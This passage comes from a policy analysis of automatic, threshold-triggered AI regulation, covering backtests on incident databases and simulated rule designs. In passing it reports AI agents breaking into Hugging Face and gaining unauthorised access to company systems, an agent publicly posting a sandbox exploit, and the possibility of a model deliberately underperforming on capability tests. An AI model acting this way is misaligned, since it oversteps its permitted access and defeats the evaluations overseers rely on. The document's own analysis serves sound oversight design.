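However, the same paper warns against waiting for complete evidence. If harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies it, while the drawbacks of acting early often only add up. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that officials should sometimes act on partial information, such as interim results from tests for dangerous capabilities. This supports giving officials discretion to tighten *sooner* than a rule would, but gives little support to letting them tighten later, as they did in several of the cases described earlier. Delhi's commission waited for air quality to improve,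 and EPA took more than six years to reclassify St. Louis.

Officials sometimes have good reasons to delay, as bank regulators did in March 2020, but delaying should require a stronger justification than tightening early. A regulator could be allowed to tighten before the average reaches 10 if it sees a new danger, but have to meet a much higher standard to delay once the average gets there.

### Defaults, expiry dates and emergency overrides

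One compromise is to tighten requirements automatically unless officials publish reasons not to. In the running example, the order would go out as soon as the average reached 10. The regulator could withdraw it only within fourteen days, in a published decision that identified the evidence against tightening, such as a batch of duplicate reports.

A stronger version requires lawmakers who block an automatic measure to pass a substitute. In 2010 Congress created a board to propose savings if Medicare spending was on course to exceed a target. The proposals were to take effect unless Congress passed alternatives that saved as much. Nobody ever served on the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018. A legislature can still repeal the whole arrangement, but requiring a substitute makes it harder to grant a quiet exception.

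Suspensions also need expiry dates. In March 2020 the EU activated an escape clause that let governments depart from its budget limits during the pandemic. It set no end date, and the clause stayed active until the end of 2023, with the EU later citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices as well. A suspension of an AI rule could end after 60 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, and the law could limit the number of renewals.

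When harm grows fast, even a short suspension lets it rise considerably. With a four-month doubling time and a three-month averaging window, incidents in the running example reach 30 a month before stricter requirements take effect. Suspending the rule for two months raises that to about 42. Lawmakers could reduce the damage by suspending only part of the response, for instance postponing audits but still limiting what agents can do without human approval.

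An emergency override should let officials restrict a dangerous system without waiting for the monthly calculation. They may also need to exempt particular uses, such as a hospital's use of an agent it cannot replace quickly. A narrow exemption is safer than suspending the rule for everyone. A body that is not also responsible for promoting the AI industry should decide whether to grant exemptions.

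Companies must be able to challenge the figures too. He recommends that regulators give notice and reasons when a safeguard against gaming is triggered, keep records, and allow a review. The outcome check would normally lead to an investigation or closer auditing, and would not automatically trigger a penalty. To keep appeals from becoming another way to suspend the rule, the requirements could apply during the review, and companies could be compensated if the regulator miscounted.

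Lawmakers can protect the threshold by requiring a delay before any amendment that weakens it takes effect. If a higher threshold took effect only a year after its adoption, they could still correct a badly chosen number but could not use the correction to escape a tightening that was already due.

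## Testing a complete rule before adopting it

A rule whose parts each look sensible can still fail as a whole, because the window, the threshold and the delays all affect one another. Lawmakers can find many of these failures before adoption in four steps:

1. Write the rule out in full, so that two people with the same reports would order the same tightening in the same month.
2. Run it on past data, using only the figures officials would have had at the time. This is called backtesting.
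3. Run it on simulated futures in which harm stays flat, grows slowly, grows fast or jumps.
4. Compare designs on the peak level of harm, how many months late the requirements arrive, how often the rule tightens by mistake, and how many months companies spend under restrictions that nobody needed.

The first two results in the last step measure harm to the public, and the other two measure the burden on companies and their customers. Designs that do well on one pair tend to do badly on the other. Lawmakers should decide how much each result matters before they see the scores, or they may pick whichever measure favours the design they already prefer.

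### Writing the rule out

Even the running example leaves open, for example, who decides whether an incident is serious. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently graded ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, following the same written instructions. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, but with agreement that low, a count of "serious" incidents could depend heavily on who did the grading. A regulator could have two teams separately calculate a year of monthly counts, then rewrite the definitions until the teams' totals match.

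The same trial shows how backtesting can mislead. The MIT team revised its grading instructions for language models until the best model agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so it plans to check them on others. A threshold chosen to fit past data needs the same check. Lawmakers could, for example, choose it using incidents up to 2024 and test it on those from 2025 and 2026.

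### What the public counts show

California's official incident reports began only in 2026, so a longer backtest has to use public collections. The AI Incident Database has the most stable records. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Human editors check each submission, which makes the entries more reliable but slower to appear. The database's coverage favours English-language media.

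For 2026, the numbers that editors give to new entries show how fast the database is growing.

| Period when editors added the entries | New entries | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

These are the dates the incidents were entered, and many of them happened much earlier. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local news. Fifteen of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, and they account for more than a third of the increase over the previous three months.

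The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news in many languages and identify events involving harm from AI. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also records *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm. The category is broad. In mid-September 2026, it included a speech by the UN's human rights chief and a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive. The monitor then held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in total, but about two days later another OECD page gave the total as 17,048. The OECD may have revised its records or applied a different filter. Either way, a rule tied to that total could have produced a different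 result without any change in harm.

The MIT tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of harm and severity. Its totals therefore rise and fall with the database's, so it isn't a third independent count. It can still help narrow a count to one kind of harm. MIT finds, for instance, that about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voice or images.

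The Loss of Control Observatory is closer to what a rule for AI agents would need. It collects posts on X from people whose AI systems acted against their wishes, and is run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute (The News International, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month*, 2026). It logged 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far (Sina, *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026). Most of the posts came from software developers. Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory thinks its figures are too low, because it counts an incident only if someone notices it, recognises its importance and posts about it.

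The counts differ partly because they use different units. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) counts the Observatory's roughly 300 July incidents as one event because they reached the monitor as one news story.

Counts from the same database can differ for the same year. The news site TechRound (2026) reported an analysis that found 346 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI found. Later additions could explain the difference, since Stanford HAI notes that the totals for past years keep changing.

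### Would a rule have fired before the summer of 2026?

The obvious test of a simple rule is whether it would have tightened requirements before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident the AI Incident Database dates to July 11, 2026. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, noted that other agent incidents came to light around the same time, including three in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to companies' working systems.

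A rule that passes is easy to find with hindsight. A threshold of ten incidents of any kind a month would have passed, because the AI Incident Database averaged 19 a month in 2024. But it would have responded largely to deepfakes, fraud and other harms that have little to do with agents. A threshold of 400 a month on the OECD's count would have triggered the rule in January 2026, but that count also covers every kind of AI, and the peak could reflect a surge in news coverage.

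A rule designed to detect a rise would probably have failed. Suppose the rule fired when new entries in the AI Incident Database reached two and a half times their earlier level, the ratio in the running example. From February to April 2026, the last full batch before the summer, editors added only 8% more entries than from August to October 2025. The batch for May to July was 36% larger than the one before, still far too small an increase to trigger the rule. Atherton published that batch on August 11, a month after the breach.

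Counting only incidents that involve agents or cybersecurity gives a more relevant test, though the sample is tiny. Atherton puts 11 of the entries from May to July in this group. Sorted by when they happened, there was one each in December, February, March and April, four in May, none in June and three in July, including the breach. The average was 1.7 a month for April to June and 0.7 for January to March, an increase to exactly two and a half times the earlier rate. On today's data, the rule would therefore have fired at the end of June, just before the breach.

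It would not have done so at the time. Editors added the April incident, in which an Anthropic model posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites, after the Hugging Face breach, as its higher entry number shows. Without it, the average for April to June was 1.3 a month, only twice the earlier level. The earlier level is also probably too low, because editors would have entered some agent incidents from those months in the previous batch. A backtest on revised data would have shown a success that the rule could not have achieved.

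The Observatory's count would not have served as a warning either. If its total for the year runs to the end of July, it logged 1,200 incidents from January to May, or 240 a month. That would make June's 158 unusually low. News reports described July's count as nearly double June's, but it was only about 28% above the January to May average. The July figure also came out on August 28, almost seven weeks after the breach.

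Even if the rule had been triggered at the end of June, it would have been too late, because companies would have had until the end of September to comply fully. The breach also happened during OpenAI's own testing, so stricter rules for agents on sale would not have applied to it. A backtest should check both when the rule would have been triggered and whether the response would have prevented the harm.

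A rule designed to detect a rise in agent incidents would therefore probably not have fired in time on the public data. Company logs might have given an earlier warning. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the companies' models. Nobody has published a monthly series of these episodes, so outsiders cannot test a rule on them.

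Better tests will need dated copies of the figures. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) shows how researchers can use them. The study compared about a year of weekly releases from ACLED, a database of political violence, to measure how long each event in Africa took to appear. It warns that such delays can bias short-term analyses and forecasts. The AI Incident Database's page on reporting lag measures only the time until the first news report, not the further wait until an editor adds the incident, which was more than three months for the April case. A regulator could start saving a monthly copy of that database now, years before it has a rule to test.

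### Three designs compared

Past data can't settle the choice, so lawmakers also need to test the rule on hypothetical scenarios. Three versions of the running example show how to compare designs. All of them tighten requirements when the average reaches 10 incidents a month.

- Design A uses a twelve-month average and the running example's standard delays.
- Design B uses a three-month average and a nowcast that removes the month's delay in reporting. The regulator drafts the strict requirements in advance, so that companies can apply them in one month instead of three.
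- Design C is Design B with a capability trigger added.

The table compares the first two. It assumes that incidents cluster as before, and that strict requirements last at least a year and then end if the twelve-month average has fallen to 6 or less.

| Test | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Months late, incidents doubling every 4 months | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| Incidents a month when requirements take effect, same growth | 57 | 18 |
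| Incidents a month when requirements take effect, doubling every 12 months | 19 | 12 |
| Extra incidents after a jump from 4 to 20 a month | 152 | 50 |
| False alarms while the true rate stays at 4 | Almost none | About one every four years |
| Needless restriction in ten quiet years | Almost none | About two years |

Design B is far better when harm grows quickly. The shorter window accounts for most of the gain, cutting incidents from 57 a month to 30 on its own. Drafting the requirements in advance then lowers that to 22, and adding the nowcast lowers it to 18. After the jump to 20 incidents a month, the shorter window prevents 54 extra incidents, drafting in advance prevents 32, and the nowcast prevents 16.

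The nowcast also causes some of the false alarms, because scaling up partial reports raises the share of months in which the average reaches 10 by chance from about 2% to about 3%. A regulator that can make only some of these changes should therefore add the nowcast last, especially if companies' reporting speeds are unstable.

At the $12 million a month assumed earlier, two years of needless restriction cost almost $290 million. Suppose incidents also jump once to 20 a month in the same decade, and the requirements stop all the extra ones. Design B then prevents about 100 more incidents than Design A, at nearly $3 million each. That is cheap if a typical incident shuts down a hospital, but expensive if it deletes replaceable files.

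Raising Design B's threshold from 10 to 12 improves this trade-off by using part of the time saved by acting faster to wait for stronger evidence. The average would then reach the threshold by chance in about 1% of months, which means a false alarm roughly every twelve years. With a four-month doubling time, incidents would be at 22 a month when the requirements took effect, compared with 18 under the threshold of 10 and 57 under Design A.

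If lawmakers want to keep incidents below 10 a month, however, even Design B works poorly. With a four-month doubling time, its threshold would have to be 5.5. That is at least above the current level of 4, but the nowcast average would reach it by chance in about a quarter of months.

Each of these scenarios is a single, simple future. A fuller test would generate many futures with random doubling times, clusters and jumps, run every design on the same set, and report the worst tenth of results as well as the average. It should also include futures chosen to make each design fail, such as a year of very fast growth for Design A and a sudden change in how quickly companies report for Design B.

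### Adding a capability trigger

For Design C, suppose again that agents become able to break into well-defended companies when their 50% time horizon reaches 32 hours, and that horizons double every four months. In the worst case, a model waits two months for its next test, and then the test, the decision and its application take a month each. The response takes five months, or 1.25 doublings, so the trigger should be at 32 ÷ 2^1.25, or 13.5 hours.

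Whether this trigger helps depends on what causes the harm.

| Cause | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach 32 hours on schedule, and incidents jump from 4 to 20 a month | 50 extra incidents | None, if the requirements work |
| Customers connect existing agents to payment systems, and incidents jump from 4 to 20 a month | 50 extra incidents | 50 extra incidents |
| Use of an unchanged model makes incidents double every 4 months | 18 a month when requirements take effect | 18 a month when requirements take effect |
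| Models pass 13.5 hours but break-ins never rise | No restriction | Restriction with no benefit |

In the first case, the requirements may take effect up to two months before they are needed, at a cost of up to $24 million. In the second and third, the capability trigger never fires because the models have not changed, so the requirements depend entirely on the incident count. The capability trigger would also fail to fire if a model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

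The last case is a new kind of false alarm, and it could last much longer than one caused by a chance cluster of incidents. A year of low incident counts would normally end the strict requirements, but a model that has passed 13.5 hours will still be above that level a year later. Design C therefore needs a separate loosening rule for its capability trigger, such as an expiry date that the regulator can extend only with new evidence of danger.

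A new model can also pass both levels at once. If one model has a horizon of 12 hours and the next has 40, no model sets off the trigger in advance. Design C still helps if developers must test before release and wait for the requirements to apply, because the delay then falls on them. If they only have to test every two months, the new model could be on sale for weeks before anyone learns that it has passed both levels.

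### A simulated AI market

The tests so far leave out how companies, customers and investors respond. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that includes these responses. Six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also has four kinds of investor, the news media, a regulator and an evaluator that publishes test scores. Each month, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. Spending more on safety makes incidents less likely. Half of incidents are minor and 7% are critical.

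The regulator can't see how capable or safe the models really are. It responds to public scores, incidents and news coverage by imposing progressively stricter measures, with a waiting period between interventions. In some runs, language models make the decisions for developers, investors and the regulator, and in others fixed rules do.

In one example run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month, but the regulator did not order an audit of the company until five months later. By the end of the run, the company's share had recovered to about 68%. Customers reacted to the incident long before the regulator did, although a single run can't show how often that would happen.

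The main experiment by Dave and colleagues compared public tests with private ones, whose questions and scoring developers could not see. It did not study regulation. They measured the gap between a model's score and how well it served the customers who needed that skill. When language models made the decisions, keeping tests private narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three, in all ten runs. When fixed rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on 9 of 13.

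The gap widened when the private version of a test gave more credit for skills that developers had already built up. For example, the private version of a clinical reasoning test shifted credit from medical knowledge to general reasoning, where models were stronger. Scores rose, but the models were no better for customers who needed medical knowledge. Under Design C, a regulator might keep its capability tests secret to prevent gaming, but a secret test that measures the wrong skill could still cause requirements to tighten too early or too late.

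The simulation never varied the incident thresholds or waiting periods, so it provides no evidence about which ones work best. It is therefore less informative about automatic rules than He's simulation, which compared kinds of regulation. Dave and colleagues describe their model as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market". Many of its features are assumptions, including how customers' needs differ and how the tests weight each skill. In one small comparison, the direction of the effect on market concentration depended on whether language models or fixed rules made the decisions.

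Someone could adapt the simulation to test an automatic rule, since its code is public and it already has a regulator that responds to incidents. The regulator learns of incidents in the month they happen, and its measures reach developers at the start of the next month. For the test to be useful, it would have to include delays in discovering incidents, reporting them and applying the measures, and try several thresholds and waiting periods on the same random events.

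The waiting periods especially need testing, because harm that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold during a six-month wait between rungs. An adapted simulation could show whether a shorter wait or a larger first step would lead to less harm.
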